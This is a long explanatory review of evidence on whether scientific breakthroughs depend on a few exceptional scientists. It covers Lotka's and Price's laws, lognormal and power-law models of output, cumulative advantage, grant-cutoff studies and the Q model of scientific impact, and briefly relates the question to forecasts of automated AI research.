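# Do scientific breakthroughs depend on a few exceptional minds? The evidence, and what it means for AI research

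## What is claimed, and what "heavy-tailed" means

A small share of scientists writes a large share of the papers, collects a large share of the citations and makes many of the celebrated discoveries. There are two opposing hypotheses about how science advances. The Newton hypothesis is that a few great scientists do most of the work that matters, and that they build mainly on the work of earlier great scientists. Its name comes from Newton's remark that he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants. The Ortega hypothesis is that progress depends on many modest contributions, without which the famous ones could not happen. Forecasters of AI progress care about the dispute because it bears on whether automated research would advance mainly through one very capable system or through many systems and people working together.

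The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset might not have accepted the hypothesis that bears his name. In *The Revolt of the Masses*, he wrote that experimental science owed much of its progress to "men astoundingly mediocre", but he meant this as a complaint about specialisation. He attributed this progress to mechanisation. Once a science has solid and exact methods, a person can work on one small part of it, use the method as they would a machine, and get plenty of results without understanding the science's foundations. Somebody still has to supply the method, and the passage doesn't rule out that a few exceptional people did.

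The modern argument began when the sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole, in *The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972), concluded from citations that a relatively small number of physicists produce the work on which later discoveries in physics build. In *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?* (2010), Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff add another position, Turner and Chubin's Ecclesiastes hypothesis, which holds that advances come largely from chance. They also note that the answer matters to research funders, who have to decide whether to concentrate money on elite scientists or build capacity across the whole profession.

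### Four claims that people run together

Someone who holds that breakthroughs depend on a few exceptional minds is usually asserting four things at once:

- Output is unequal.
- The inequality reflects lasting differences in ability.
- The leading scientists would be hard to replace.
- Individuals originate ideas, while groups only develop them.

Each of these can be true while the next is false.

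A very unequal distribution need not reflect differences in talent. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, a survey of very skewed distributions, gives the example of family names in the United States. There are around 1.5 million, and the most common 1% cover about 75% of the population. Turner and Chubin explained inequality in science along similar lines, according to a long review of the dispute on the blog Nintil. They argued that differences in talent are real but marginal, that luck singles out one scientist from many near-equals, and that the resulting prestige accounts for the rest of the inequality. (Nintil's author finds such small differences in talent implausible, given research on intelligence and creativity.) Donald Braben, whose book *Scientific Freedom* Nintil quotes, offers another explanation. He supposes that about 300 researchers transformed their fields in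 the twentieth century, but he thinks that almost every serious researcher is at some time capable of a great discovery and that few are ready to take the risk.

Even if scientists differ widely in ability throughout their lives, the ablest are not necessarily hard to replace. Replaceability here means how soon and how well others would have made a discovery if its discoverer had been absent. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), the sociologist Robert Merton defined scientific geniuses as people whose discoveries others would eventually have made anyway, but only through the combined work of a considerable number of scientists of varying talent. By this definition, a genius is worth many ordinary scientists, but the genius's absence would delay discoveries and perhaps do the field no other harm.

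How long a discovery would have taken without its discoverer is a separate question. The Coles, in a passage that Nintil reproduces, treated replaceability as a matter of degree. In their view, every scientist has "functional equivalents", people who could have done the same work, but a physicist of Murray Gell-Mann's rank has few, while someone who wrote a minor paper that Gell-Mann cited has many. Merton himself warned that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that nobody has properly identified. Historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many others tried and failed, so they cannot say how many competent people must work on a problem for a field to be fairly sure of a solution.

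Finally, a scientist can be hard to replace without being an originator. The person a laboratory can't easily replace may be the one who makes an unreliable instrument work, or who sees which of a colleague's hunches deserves two years of effort. In a passage of *East of Eden* reprinted by The Marginalian (2014), John Steinbeck denied that two people had ever created anything together in art, mathematics or philosophy, and wrote that "the group never invents anything". He would have called what these scientists do building and extending.

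Steinbeck's line makes two claims. Merton accepts the first, that individual men and women rather than "the group" think up imaginative ideas, but this is nearly trivial because only individuals have brains. He rejects the second, that they do so apart from their colleagues, their field's shared problems and the values of the people around them. Whether working around others makes individuals more or less likely to have a good idea is an empirical question that the first claim does not settle.

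The line between originating and developing an idea is hard to draw. Nintil breaks the history of CRISPR gene editing into four steps: noticing odd repetitive sequences in certain bacteria, finding out what they are for, turning them into an editing tool, and improving the tool. None of these was a revolution on the scale of Einstein's. Finding out what the sequences are for developed the original observation, and it was also the new idea that the tool depends on. Any count of originators and developers therefore depends partly on where one draws the line.

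### How heavy is a heavy tail?

The inequality needs a measure before anyone can argue about its causes. Three kinds of distribution matter here.

A normal distribution, or bell curve, arises when many small independent influences add up. Extreme values are rare and not very far from the average. If a quantity has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the top 1% of people average about 140 and hold about 1.4% of the total.

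A quantity has a lognormal distribution if its logarithm follows a bell curve. This distribution arises when many independent influences multiply. Most values are modest, and a few are many times larger than the median.

In a power-law distribution, also called a Pareto distribution, the frequency of a value falls as a fixed power of its size. Each doubling of size cuts the frequency by the same factor, no matter how large the value already is.

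A heavy-tailed distribution is one in which a few very large values make up a substantial share of the total. In *How much does performance differ between people?*, a literature review written with hiring in mind, Daniel and Todd recommend asking what share of the total the top 1% or 0.1% holds, rather than treating heavy-tailedness as a yes-or-no property of the curve at infinity, as mathematicians usually do. They are right, because a tail that becomes heavy only at values no scientist will ever reach doesn't matter in practice. They also separate heavy tails from high variance, since neither implies the other. If half of a population scores 0 and half scores 100, the variance is large, but the top 1% hold only 2% of the total.

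Suppose output is lognormal, so that its natural logarithm follows a bell curve, and call the standard deviation of that curve the spread, s. The cut-off for the top 1% of scientists lies 2.33 standard deviations above the middle of the curve. Weighting each scientist by output moves the whole curve up by s standard deviations, because productive scientists count for more. The same cut-off then lies only 2.33 − s standard deviations above the middle. The top 1% therefore account for a share Φ(s − 2.33) of total output, where Φ(x) is the fraction of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

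| Spread s | Share of the total held by the top 1% | 99th percentile as a multiple of the median |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 3% | about 3 |
| 1 | about 9% | about 10 |
| 1.5 | about 20% | about 33 |

All three rows are lognormal, so you can tell almost nothing from that label about how much the best people matter. In the first row, the top 1% hold about the same share as Daniel and Todd report for cooks and mail carriers, 3 to 3.7%. Multiplying factors together doesn't guarantee a heavy tail either. If two independent quantities each have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the top 1% of their products hold only about 1.6% of the total. It would take more than forty factors that vary this little to reach a spread of 1, but only four with a spread of 0.5 each. The argument that a few people must dominate research because it needs intelligence, effort and good judgement all at once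 is incomplete without an estimate of how widely each factor varies.

Lognormals and power laws are hard to tell apart in real data. *Gibrat's law for cities* (2009) explains that a lognormal looks like a power law whose exponent slowly rises as values grow. The two nearly coincide over a limited range, but the lognormal eventually falls faster than any power law. *Economic returns of research* mentions both shapes for scientific output, a power law from Alfred Lotka and a lognormal from William Shockley, and notes that a wide lognormal can look like a power law over a long range.

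The power law and the lognormal differ seriously only in the far tail. When frequency falls as size to the power −α, with α above 2, the top fraction P of the population holds a share P^((α−2)/(α−1)) of the total. With α = 3, the top 1% hold 10%, much as they do under a lognormal with s = 1. For the top one in a million, however, the power law gives a share about eleven times as large as the lognormal does. An estimate of how much a once-in-a-century figure contributes, if based on a few thousand scientists, therefore depends on which curve the researcher assumes, and the data don't determine that choice.

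### Realised and expected output

All these shares describe realised output, which is what scientists turned out to produce. Expected output is what a well-informed observer could have predicted of each scientist beforehand. Daniel and Todd call these "ex-post" and "ex-ante" performance. They build their review around the distinction because a funder or employer can only choose people based on expected output.

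The lognormal example also shows how much the share of output produced by the top scientists can differ from the share produced by those who looked most promising beforehand. Suppose that realised output has a spread of 1.5, so that the top 1% of scientists produce 20% of it. The variance of the logarithm of output has two independent parts, one that an observer could have predicted and one that nobody could. Output is equally skewed whatever the size of each part. If half the variance is predictable, the 1% of scientists who looked most promising will on average produce about 10% of the total. If a tenth is predictable, they will produce about 3%, and if none is, they will produce 1%, the same as their share of the headcount.

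Daniel and Todd found that realised output is heavy-tailed in many fields, but to very different degrees. The top 1% account for anywhere from 4% to over 80% of the total, depending on the field. Among companies funded by the start-up investor Y Combinator, the top 0.5% make up more than two thirds of the market value. Daniel and Todd's evidence on expected output is more limited. Science is the only field where they report a heavy tail with some confidence, because past citations predict later citations and awards, including Nobel Prizes, and scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad predict later success in mathematics. They add that such correlations don't establish the shape of the distribution, since a predictor can work well whether the differences it predicts are modest or huge.

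Their best guess is that expected output is often moderately to extremely heavy-tailed in complex work whose results can range over many orders of magnitude. They call this debatable, describe their literature review as shallow, and report that it left them slightly less confident. They also think an unsure decision-maker should lean somewhat towards assuming heavy tails, because even a modest chance of a very heavy tail raises the share of output expected from the top performers.

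Readers of the review objected more to its measures than to its arithmetic. Daniel and Todd mention that the top 1% of bestselling authors stay on the *New York Times* list more than 25 times as long as the median author on it. One commenter replied that such an author is probably a little more talented in a winner-takes-most market, and that citations work similarly. Another asked whether a funder should pay a thousand times more for a scientist who gets a thousand times the citations, if the runner-up's work would have been nearly as good. Daniel and Todd agreed that outcomes don't necessarily reflect talent.

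The objection also applies to expected output, which is easy to mistake for ability. Past citations may predict future ones because the scientist is good. They may also do so because early success brings resources and attention that lead to further success, a process called cumulative advantage. Olympiad scores are harder to explain this way, since contestants earn them before they have a scientific career, though a medal also brings opportunities.

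### What each kind of evidence can test

Counts of papers, citations and prizes measure how unequal scientists' actual output is, but they don't show why, because quite different processes can produce the same distribution. Models of careers can help explain the inequality because they use data on the same scientists over time. If early work predicts later work after the model has allowed for luck and accumulated advantage, that is evidence for lasting differences between people.

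Records of discoveries offer some evidence about whether scientists are replaceable. Citations indicate whose work later scientists used, and when several people independently make the same discovery, that discovery did not depend on any one of them. Both kinds of record leave out the people who tried and failed. Natural experiments come closest to a direct test. When a leading scientist dies early or is driven abroad by politics, researchers can compare the field that lost the person with similar fields that did not. This comparison measures the effect of losing one person while the rest of the system stays intact, which may be much smaller than the effect of losing the whole elite.

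Testing the claim about originating and developing means comparing people who work alone with people who work together. Researchers can do this on a very large scale using papers and patents, but scientists choose their collaborators and their problems, so a difference between small and large teams may come from the kind of problem each takes on. Laboratory experiments remove that difficulty by assigning people at random to work alone or in groups. However, the participants usually spend about an hour on a task somebody else has set, and choosing the problem is a large part of what an original scientist does.

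## Counts of papers and citations per scientist

### Lotka's law and Price's law

The oldest law about scientists' output comes from *The frequency distribution of scientific productivity* (Lotka, 1926). Lotka counted the papers under every personal name beginning with A or B in the index of *Chemical Abstracts*, which listed practically all chemical research from 1907 to 1916. Of the 6,891 authors he found, about 58% had one paper, 15% had two, 7% had three, and one man had 346.

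Under Lotka's law, the number of authors with n papers is about 1/n² of the number with one paper. For every 100 authors with one paper, there should be about 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten.

Under Lotka's law, the number of authors with n papers is proportional to 1/n², so the number of papers they write is proportional to n × 1/n², or 1/n. This calculation assumes that nobody writes more than 100 papers, because without a ceiling the law implies an infinite number of papers. The sum of 1/n² from 1 to 100 is 1.635, and the terms from 10 upwards contribute 0.095, so about 6% of authors have ten or more papers. The sum of 1/n over the same range is 5.19, and the terms from 10 upwards contribute 2.36, so these authors write about 45% of the papers. Lotka's data on real chemists are close to these figures, with 7% of authors having ten or more papers and writing 46% of the total.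 The top 1% wrote 16%.

Lotka fitted his line only to authors with up to 30 papers, because the numbers beyond that point fluctuated too much. Bensman and Smolinsky (2017), in *Lotka's inverse square law of scientific productivity*, criticise him for cutting off so much of the upper end, which is where any exceptional scientists would be. Here is how the law compares with his complete table:

| Papers in ten years | Authors expected under the 1/n² law | Authors Lotka counted |
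|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,189 | 3,991 |
| 2–9 | 2,261 | 2,416 |
| 10–19 | 226 | 312 |
| 20–99 | 173 | 168 |
| 100 or more | 42 | 4 |

The law does well until it reaches the very top, where it expects ten times too many people.

In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price proposed that half of a field's papers come from the square root of its number of authors. That would be 10 people in a field of 100 and 100 people in a field of 10,000, so the elite would become a smaller fraction of the field as it grew. Price's law follows approximately from Lotka's if there is no upper limit on the number of papers per author. Among 6,891 authors, the most prolific would then have about 4,200 papers, and half of all papers would come from the roughly 86 authors with at least 49 each. Price's law gives a similar number, 83, which is the square root of 6,891.

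But no chemist wrote 4,200 papers in ten years. In Lotka's table, the top 83 authors wrote about 18% of the papers, and the top 604 or so wrote half. Glänzel and Schubert (1985), in *Price distribution*, worked out the distribution that would satisfy Price's law exactly and found no evidence that scientists' publications follow it.

### Abilities that multiply

William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, reported in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957) that some researchers publish at least fifty times as fast as others, a far bigger difference than people show in how fast they run a mile or speak. In one of his samples, 161 staff at the Los Alamos laboratory published 258 papers in four years, but more than a third of the staff published nothing. Another sample was 100 staff at Brookhaven National Laboratory, who had 177 papers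 after he divided the credit for joint work. He found that output was approximately lognormal, and proposed that it is skewed this way because it depends on several abilities multiplied together.

*William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot of papers*, a post on the blog Dynamic Ecology, lists the eight abilities he suggested: thinking of a good problem, working on it, recognising a worthwhile result, knowing when to stop and write up, writing adequately, profiting from criticism, deciding to submit the paper, and persisting with changes. Someone who is 50% better than average at each of these will produce 1.5⁸, or about 25, times as many papers as average.

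How rare such people are depends on how much the abilities vary. Suppose the eight abilities are independent and lognormally distributed, and someone one standard deviation above the typical person in any of them is 50% better at it. Only about one person in 2.5 million would be at least 50% better at all eight. However, people can make up for ordinary ability at some steps by being much better at others, so about one in 430 would reach 25 times the typical output. The top 1% would write about 12% of the papers. Modest differences in ability could therefore produce a substantial skew, if the abilities really are independent. But five of Shockley's eight steps concern writing up and publishing, so his model is better at explaining who publishes a lot than who discovers a lot.

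The physicist Clarence Zener used fewer factors. *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity* (Zener, 1968) assumes that each factor is equally likely to take any value between zero and a fixed maximum. The average of each factor is then half its maximum, so with n factors the highest possible output is 2ⁿ times the average. Three factors fitted all of Shockley's data on papers. At Los Alamos, where the average was 1.6 papers, the maximum should have been eight times that, or about 13. Zener took the three factors to be curiosity, ability to learn and intellectual vigour, though the data don't show what the factors are. He was especially pleased to get three because he had told students for years that research required these three qualities.

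In *Statistical Theories of Success*, Zener (1970) later applied the same method to Lotka's chemists. He concluded that eight factors were needed to explain their output, and seven to explain that of the members of a professional society of clinical chemists. He suggested that the extra factors were mostly circumstances that vary more across a profession than inside one laboratory, such as time for research, facilities, technical help and stimulating colleagues. In his model, the top 1% produce about 6% of the output with three factors and about 23% with eight. If he was right, much of the skew among Lotka's chemists came from where they worked.

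The figure of eight factors is uncertain because it depends on one unusual author. Zener set it by comparing the average author's output with that of the most prolific author, Abderhalden, who had 346 papers. Lotka had warned in a footnote that these were not the work of one person unassisted. Without Abderhalden, the same rule gives six factors, although a curve with eight also fits the other chemists well.

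### Larger counts

Ruiz-Castillo and Costas (2014), in *The Skewness of Scientific Productivity*, counted 7.7 million articles that about 9.6 million people published between 2003 and 2011. On average across 30 fields, 69% of authors published only one article in those nine years, while the most productive 5.9% accounted for about 35% of the total. The 69% may be too high, because the software that matches articles to people sometimes splits one person into several. Average output ranged from about 1.5 articles per author in sociology to 8.2 in astronomy, but the shape of the distribution was very similar in every field. Price's law, under which half the articles come from a group the size of the square root of the number of authors, fails here too. Even in the smallest field, that group is only 0.5% of authors, who could hardly have written half the articles if the top 5.9% typically wrote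 about a third.

The skew looks milder among people who already have academic posts. Abramo, D'Angelo and Soldatenkova (2017), in *An investigation on the skewness patterns and fractal nature of research productivity*, studied 31,532 Italian professors in 180 of Italy's 370 official research fields. Each professor belongs to one field, so they could start from a list of professors and include those who had published nothing. They divided each paper's citations by the average for cited Italian papers of the same year and subject, then multiplied that by the professor's share of the credit. A professor's score is the yearly total.

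In organic chemistry, a professor needed about four times the average score to be in the top 3%. A lognormal with a spread of 1, in which the top 1% hold about 9% of the total, gives almost the same figure. The chemistry fields also differed from one another more than fields did in the worldwide data. They ranged from 0.27 to 0.75 on an index of skewness that is 0 for a symmetrical distribution and cannot exceed 1. For worldwide article counts, the index is 1 in every field because more than half of the authors have one article. Many of those authors were probably students or occasional collaborators, whereas professors have passed several rounds of selection.

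The choice of whom to include can even reverse a comparison between fields. In *Which Scientific Elite?*, Larivière, Macaluso and colleagues (2009) obtained a list of all 13,479 university researchers in Quebec and found that nearly a third had published nothing in eight years in the roughly 9,000 journals their database covered. Papers were more concentrated in education than in any of the other eight fields, with 9.2% of all researchers writing 80% of them. Once researchers with no papers were left out, 54% of those remaining in education accounted for 80% of the papers, and the field became the most evenly spread. Many of the people with no papers may have published books, or articles in French-language journals outside the database.

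A scientist's totals also depend on the database. *A Review of Theory and Practice in Scientometrics* (Mingers and Leydesdorff, 2015) describes a count of publications at three British business schools. The most prolific researcher had 109 publications. Google Scholar contained 92% of them, and Web of Science, the source of most of the figures above, contained 40%.

### The most productive authors

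Neither a plain power law nor a lognormal describes the top of these distributions well. Smolinsky (2015), in *Discrete power law with exponential cutoff and Lotka's Law*, refitted Lotka's chemists with a power law multiplied by a factor that shrinks by about 1.7% with every additional paper. The factor barely changes the expected number of authors with five papers, but it cuts the expected number with 100 by more than four fifths. This curve fitted far better than the plain power law. Smolinsky cautions that in a sample of nearly 7,000 even small differences between curves look statistically decisive, but the difference here is large, with four authors where the 1/n² law predicts 42.

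A fitted lognormal can underestimate or overestimate the output of the most productive authors. Cortés, Perote and Mora-Valencia (2016), in *The productivity of top researchers*, fitted one to 140,971 authors in the leading journals of 18 fields and found that it underestimated their output. In agronomy, an author needed 15 papers to be in the top 0.05%, but the fitted lognormal implied six. They did not test a power law. Zener found the opposite in Lotka's data, where a lognormal that matches the less productive authors overestimates the output of the most productive. The disagreement is probably partly due to method. Most authors have exactly one paper, and Zener subtracted that paper before fitting, while Cortés and colleagues did not. Nicholls (1989), in *Bibliometric modeling processes and the empirical validity of Lotka's Law*, had already complained that most tests of Lotka's law were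 inconclusive because their methods differed so much.

Extending a plain power law upwards from ordinary careers is therefore an unreliable way to estimate the contribution of a once-in-a-century scientist, because it exaggerates the top of the distribution even among ordinary chemists over ten years. Even a perfect fit would not explain the inequality. Lotka thought that the form of such a distribution "throws little or no light" on what produces it.

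### Whose papers, and how good?

Most modern counts give every co-author full credit, which can lead to absurd totals. The 2012 paper announcing the discovery of the Higgs boson has 2,932 authors and had over 4,000 citations when Mingers and Leydesdorff wrote. A full count credits each author with the paper and all its citations. In Ruiz-Castillo and Costas's physics data, one author has 1,547 articles in nine years, or more than three a week.

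Dividing credit among coauthors changes these totals a great deal but has little effect on the overall skew. When Ruiz-Castillo and Costas split each article among its authors, their results stayed essentially the same. Zener's three factors were consistent with Shockley's counts from both Brookhaven, where he had divided the credit, and Los Alamos, where he had not. Lotka credited each joint paper only to its senior author and also found a steep skew.

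One reason is that dividing credit equally doesn't correct for laboratory heads who sign their groups' papers. Suppose ten junior researchers each write four papers and add the head's name. With full credit, the head has 40 papers and each junior has four. With divided credit, the head has 20 and each junior has two. Either way, the head looks ten times as productive as each junior, whether the head supplied all of the ideas or none of them. In the life sciences, where the order of names usually reflects who did what, Abramo and colleagues did somewhat better by giving different positions different weights. But this still relies on authors listing themselves honestly.

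Counting citations instead of papers makes more difference. Larivière and colleagues found that citations were more concentrated than papers. Across the natural sciences, engineering and medicine, 15–20% of researchers received 80% of the citations. The top researchers also varied with the measure. About 20% of the Quebec researchers were in the top tenth for at least one of papers, citations, number of grants or grant money, but only 3.2% were in the top tenth for all four. Many more, 6.9% out of a possible 10%, were in the top tenth for both papers and citations, partly because someone with more papers has more chances to be cited. Ruiz-Castillo and Costas used average citations per article instead and found almost no correlation (0.02) with the number of articles. A list of the most prolific scientists is therefore a poor guide to whose typical paper matters most.

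Lotka also tried counting only important work. He used Felix Auerbach's tables of the history of physics, which listed outstanding contributions up to 1900, and found that 59% of the 1,325 physicists appeared only once. The 1/n² law fitted the physicists even better than it fitted the chemists, so the skew is not just a result of some people publishing many trivial papers. The top 1% of these physicists had about 11% of the entries, while the top 1% of chemists wrote 16% of the papers, so by this measure important contributions were less concentrated than papers. I wouldn't rely heavily on one compiler's selection from several centuries of work, but the comparison gives no support to the idea that the skew must get steeper as the work gets better.

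People who leave research distort the counts in another way. Someone who publishes one paper in a year and then leaves has a tenth of the output of a colleague who publishes one a year for ten years, although both published at the same rate. Smolinsky thinks Lotka's law probably arises from some such mixture of career lengths and publication rates. People who leave before publishing anything don't appear in an index of authors. Separating a scientist's publication rate from the length of their career requires tracking the same people from year to year.

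## Talent, luck and accumulated advantage in scientific careers

Scientists who publish a lot early in their careers usually keep doing so. Kwiek and Szymula (2024), in *Quantifying Lifetime Productivity Changes*, tracked about 325,000 scientists in 38 countries who had been publishing for at least 25 years and were still active in 2022. They compared each person's yearly output with that of others in the same discipline at the same career stage. Of the scientists in the top fifth early in their careers, 60% were also in the top fifth in mid-career, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Only 1.6% of those who started in the bottom fifth had reached the top fifth by then. Dividing credit for joint papers among the coauthors made almost no difference to these results.

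Still, about 40% of the scientists in the top fifth in mid-career had not been in it early in their careers. In an earlier Italian study that Kwiek and Szymula cite, only 35% of top scientists kept their rank for three four-year periods in a row. Kwiek and Szymula's own sample leaves out everyone who gave up research, so it can't be used to work out how many early top scientists left.

Kwiek and Szymula consider two explanations for this persistence. According to the "sacred spark" hypothesis, scientists differ from the start in ability and motivation. The alternative is cumulative advantage, in which success leads to more success.

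### How equals become unequal

Cumulative advantage is best known as the Matthew effect, a name Merton gave it in 1968 after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew that promises more to those who already have. He used it to describe how eminent scientists get more credit than unknown ones for similar work. In 1976 Price turned the idea into a mathematical process in which a paper gains citations at a rate proportional to the number it already has.

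Suppose two scientists are equally able and start with one citation each. Every new citation goes to one of them at random, with chances proportional to the citations each already has. Each has an even chance of getting the first new citation. Whoever gets it then has two citations to the other's one, and a two-in-three chance of getting the next. After 98 new citations, every split of the 100 from 1–99 to 99–1 is equally likely. About half the time, one scientist has at least three times as many as the other. If every citation were a fair coin toss, a gap that large would almost never occur.

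The gap also lasts. If one scientist has 80 of the first 100 citations, her long-run share will almost certainly end up between 70% and 90%. Anyone who began watching then would see her reliably outdo the other scientist, and would find that past success predicted future success very well. But if the process restarted, the other scientist would be just as likely to come out ahead. We therefore can't tell from persistent rankings whether the people at the top have more talent.

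The problem also arises outside science. *Cumulative Advantage* (2015) uses the same principle to interpret heavy-tailed output among about 625,000 people in occupations including entertainment, politics, sport, sales and manufacturing.

### Scientists just above and below a funding line

To separate the effects of advantage and ability, researchers need to compare people who were alike until some of them got lucky. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, did this with recent PhDs who had applied for a Dutch early-career grant of €250,000. The funder ranked the applicants and paid everyone above a cut-off. Applicants one or two places above or below the cut-off had nearly identical scores, so which of them got the money was close to random.

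Of the narrow winners, 26% later won a mid-career grant from the same programme, compared with 10% of the narrow losers. After eight years, the winners had received more than twice as much in later grants as the losers, a difference of about €180,000. They were also more likely to be full professors by 2018 (28% against 19%).

Only 40% of the losers applied for the mid-career grant, compared with 59% of the winners. Among those who applied, about 25% of the losers and 44% of the winners succeeded. If 59% of the winners had still applied but only 25% of those applicants had succeeded, about 15% of all the winners would have won the mid-career grant. The winners' higher application rate therefore accounts for a little under a third of the gap.

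The effect may be unusually large in the Netherlands. At six other funders in Europe and North America, 20% of applicants who narrowly won early funding won a later grant from the same funder, compared with 18% of those who narrowly missed out.

The Dutch grant had no visible effect on the winners' research record. Bol and colleagues found that applicants just above the funding line did not go on to have more publications or citations than those just below it. Higher-ranked applicants had better records after the competition, but they also had better records before it. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* found a similar result overall for early-career grants in British medicine. Winners later brought in more research income but did not otherwise differ in academic output, although women who won did gain citations. *The Impact of Funding through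 the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* found no effect on the output of Russian medical researchers. It attributes the small gains after similar contests in other countries to the maturing of young scientists who were already publishing a lot.

Early luck can clearly bring money and posts, but there is much less evidence that it causes the differences in scientists' papers and citations. *Big Science vs. Little Science* (Fortin and Currie, 2013) also found only a weak relationship between Canadian researchers' funding and their impact. However, comparisons of applicants just above and below the funding line test the effect of only one grant. Someone who narrowly misses a grant still has the same training, supervisor and university as before. Twenty years of better students and equipment might have a much larger effect.

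### Does every paper have the same chance?

A scientist could also have more hits just by making more attempts. The psychologist Dean Simonton's equal-odds rule holds that every work has the same chance of being a hit. If one paper in 100 becomes a hit, someone who writes 20 papers can expect 0.2 hits and someone who writes 200 can expect two.

The rule could hold within each career but not across scientists. A scientist's tenth paper might be as likely to be her best as her fiftieth, while each of her papers has a better chance of success than a colleague's.

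In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), Sinatra, Wang and colleagues studied 2,887 physicists who had published in the *Physical Review* journals over at least 20 years. They counted the citations each paper received in its first ten years. A physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to come at any point in the sequence of their papers. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for the first paper he published, while John Fenn won his for work he published after Yale had forced him to retire.

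Most physicists publish their best paper within 20 years of their first. To find out why, Sinatra and colleagues shuffled the citation counts among each person's papers and kept the publication dates the same. The best papers came at the same career ages as before, so their timing depends on how many papers people publish each year. Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra (2019), in *Success and luck in creative careers*, found that hits also occur at random in film, music and books.

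Sinatra and colleagues tested whether all scientists have the same odds of success with each paper. They simulated physicists who differed only in how many papers they wrote, and drew every paper's citations from the same pool. The simulation did not reproduce how citations to a physicist's best paper increase with the number of papers they write. It also gave physicists with similar numbers of papers similar citation records, whereas real physicists with equally many papers differ greatly in how often they are cited.

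### A personal factor and a luck factor

To account for those differences, Sinatra and colleagues assumed that a paper's citations are the product of two numbers, Q × p. The luck factor, p, is the potential of the project, which varies at random from paper to paper and has the same distribution for everyone. The personal factor, Q, differs between scientists but stays the same throughout a career. Shockley had also multiplied factors together, but to explain how many papers a scientist writes rather than how many citations each paper gets.

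Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, log Q + log p. Since p has the same distribution for everyone, differences between scientists in the average log citation count of their papers come from differences in Q, apart from chance. The researchers estimated Q from this average. Three physicists with about 100 papers each had Q values of 9.99, 3.31 and 1.49.

In the fitted model, log Q has a variance of 0.21 and log p has a variance of 0.93, and the two are uncorrelated. Differences in Q between scientists therefore account for 0.21/(0.21 + 0.93), or about 18%, of the variance in a single paper's log citations. The other 82% comes from luck, or at least from something else that varies between papers by the same scientist.

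Luck matters less in an average over many papers, because good and bad luck cancel out. With n papers, the luck part of the variance shrinks to 0.93/n, while the part due to Q stays at 0.21:

| Number of papers averaged | Share of the variance due to Q |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 20 | 82% |
| 50 | 92% |

A single paper thus says little about its author, but twenty say a good deal about how well that author's papers typically do.

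Physicists differ only moderately in Q. Its logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.46, so a physicist at the 99th percentile gets about 2.9 times as many citations per paper as the median physicist with the same luck. If everyone wrote the same number of papers, the top 1% by Q could expect only about 3% of the citations. Physicists differ more in how many papers they write than in Q, and those with a high Q tend to write somewhat more. Allowing for both, the top 1% could expect about 7%. But these physicists had all lasted at least 20 years in research, and Q probably varies more among everyone who starts out.

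The 18% is also much lower than a later estimate using the same model. Janosov and colleagues applied it to larger samples from 14 scientific fields and attributed roughly 52–56% of the variance to luck, leaving 44–48% for Q. Their data covered a wider range of people, which may explain part of the difference. They may also have counted some luck as Q, since an average over a short career still reflects a lot of luck.

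A high Q requires consistency, which is different from having made a breakthrough. Janosov and colleagues also calculated Q for film directors. Christopher Nolan, who has made many very popular films, has a Q of 1,719, while Michael Curtiz, who directed *Casablanca*, has 4.8. A scientist with one revolutionary paper and many routine ones would also have a low Q.

### Is Q talent?

Sinatra and colleagues describe Q as a scientist's ability to make the most of a project, but they admit they don't know where it comes from. It could partly reflect education, the scientist's institution, the size of the field or publishing habits, and the equations would be the same whether or not it did.

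Simkin (2021), in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, goes further and leaves talent out entirely. He simulated 1,000 scientists who each publish 25 papers at the start. In the first round, the model assigns 25,000 citations to these papers at random. In each later round, 90% of the new citations are copied from the previous round, to represent authors copying references from one another's papers. Scientists who already have many citations are more likely to receive these copies. The remaining 10% are self-citations. Twenty rounds represent ten years.

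In more than half of the simulation runs, at least one scientist had three or more of the 25 most-cited papers. If citations had nothing to do with who wrote a paper, the chance of this would be about 0.2%. The simulated scientists' typical citation counts also varied in much the same way as those of the real physicists, so an analyst could have calculated a Q for each of them.

Authors do copy citations from other papers' reference lists. Simkin had earlier used misprints that spread from one list to another to estimate that authors copy about 80% of citations. A made-up paper in a publisher's formatting template received 400 citations. But Simkin also reports that 27% of the winners of the Abel Prize, a leading award in mathematics, are among the most-cited 0.93% of mathematicians, and concedes that completely random citing could not produce this.

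Simkin has therefore shown that Q need not be talent, but not that it isn't. All the papers in his simulation appear at once, so it can't show how a hit affects a scientist's later papers. If fame attracts citations, papers published after a hit should be cited more than those published before it. Sinatra and colleagues found no such difference among the physicists, which counts against a strong Matthew effect. But this test is weaker than it looks, because they counted citations over ten years. A paper published five years before the hit had five more years to benefit from its author's new fame.

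Researchers can also test whether a person's works resemble each other less the further apart they are. A boost from one success should wear off, while a permanent trait should make distant works as similar as neighbouring ones. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, applied this test to software developers, measuring each project's impact by how many other packages came to depend on it. In their main analysis, only about a fifth of the persistence in a developer's impact was permanent, and the rest faded. Even the permanent part might not be ability. In the example of the two equal scientists, the advantage never fades, so this method would count it as a lasting trait. Ibrahim and Zaki therefore call the permanent part positional advantage, which they take to include skill, visibility and position on the platform.

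### Hot streaks

The assumption that Q stays constant throughout a career is also too simple. In *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2017) studied the best works of artists, film directors and 20,040 scientists. Each scientist's three most-cited papers fell at random points in the career, as the equal-odds rule predicts, but they tended to fall near one another. The top two were 1.57 times as likely to come back-to-back as expected by chance.

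Liu and colleagues explained this with a model in which a person's typical impact rises for a while and then returns to about its old level. They fitted it to each career and found that 90% of scientists had at least one such hot streak, and about two thirds of those scientists had only one. A streak in science most often lasted around 3.7 years. Because streaks begin at random points in the sequence of papers, the best paper, viewed alone, also seems to come at random.

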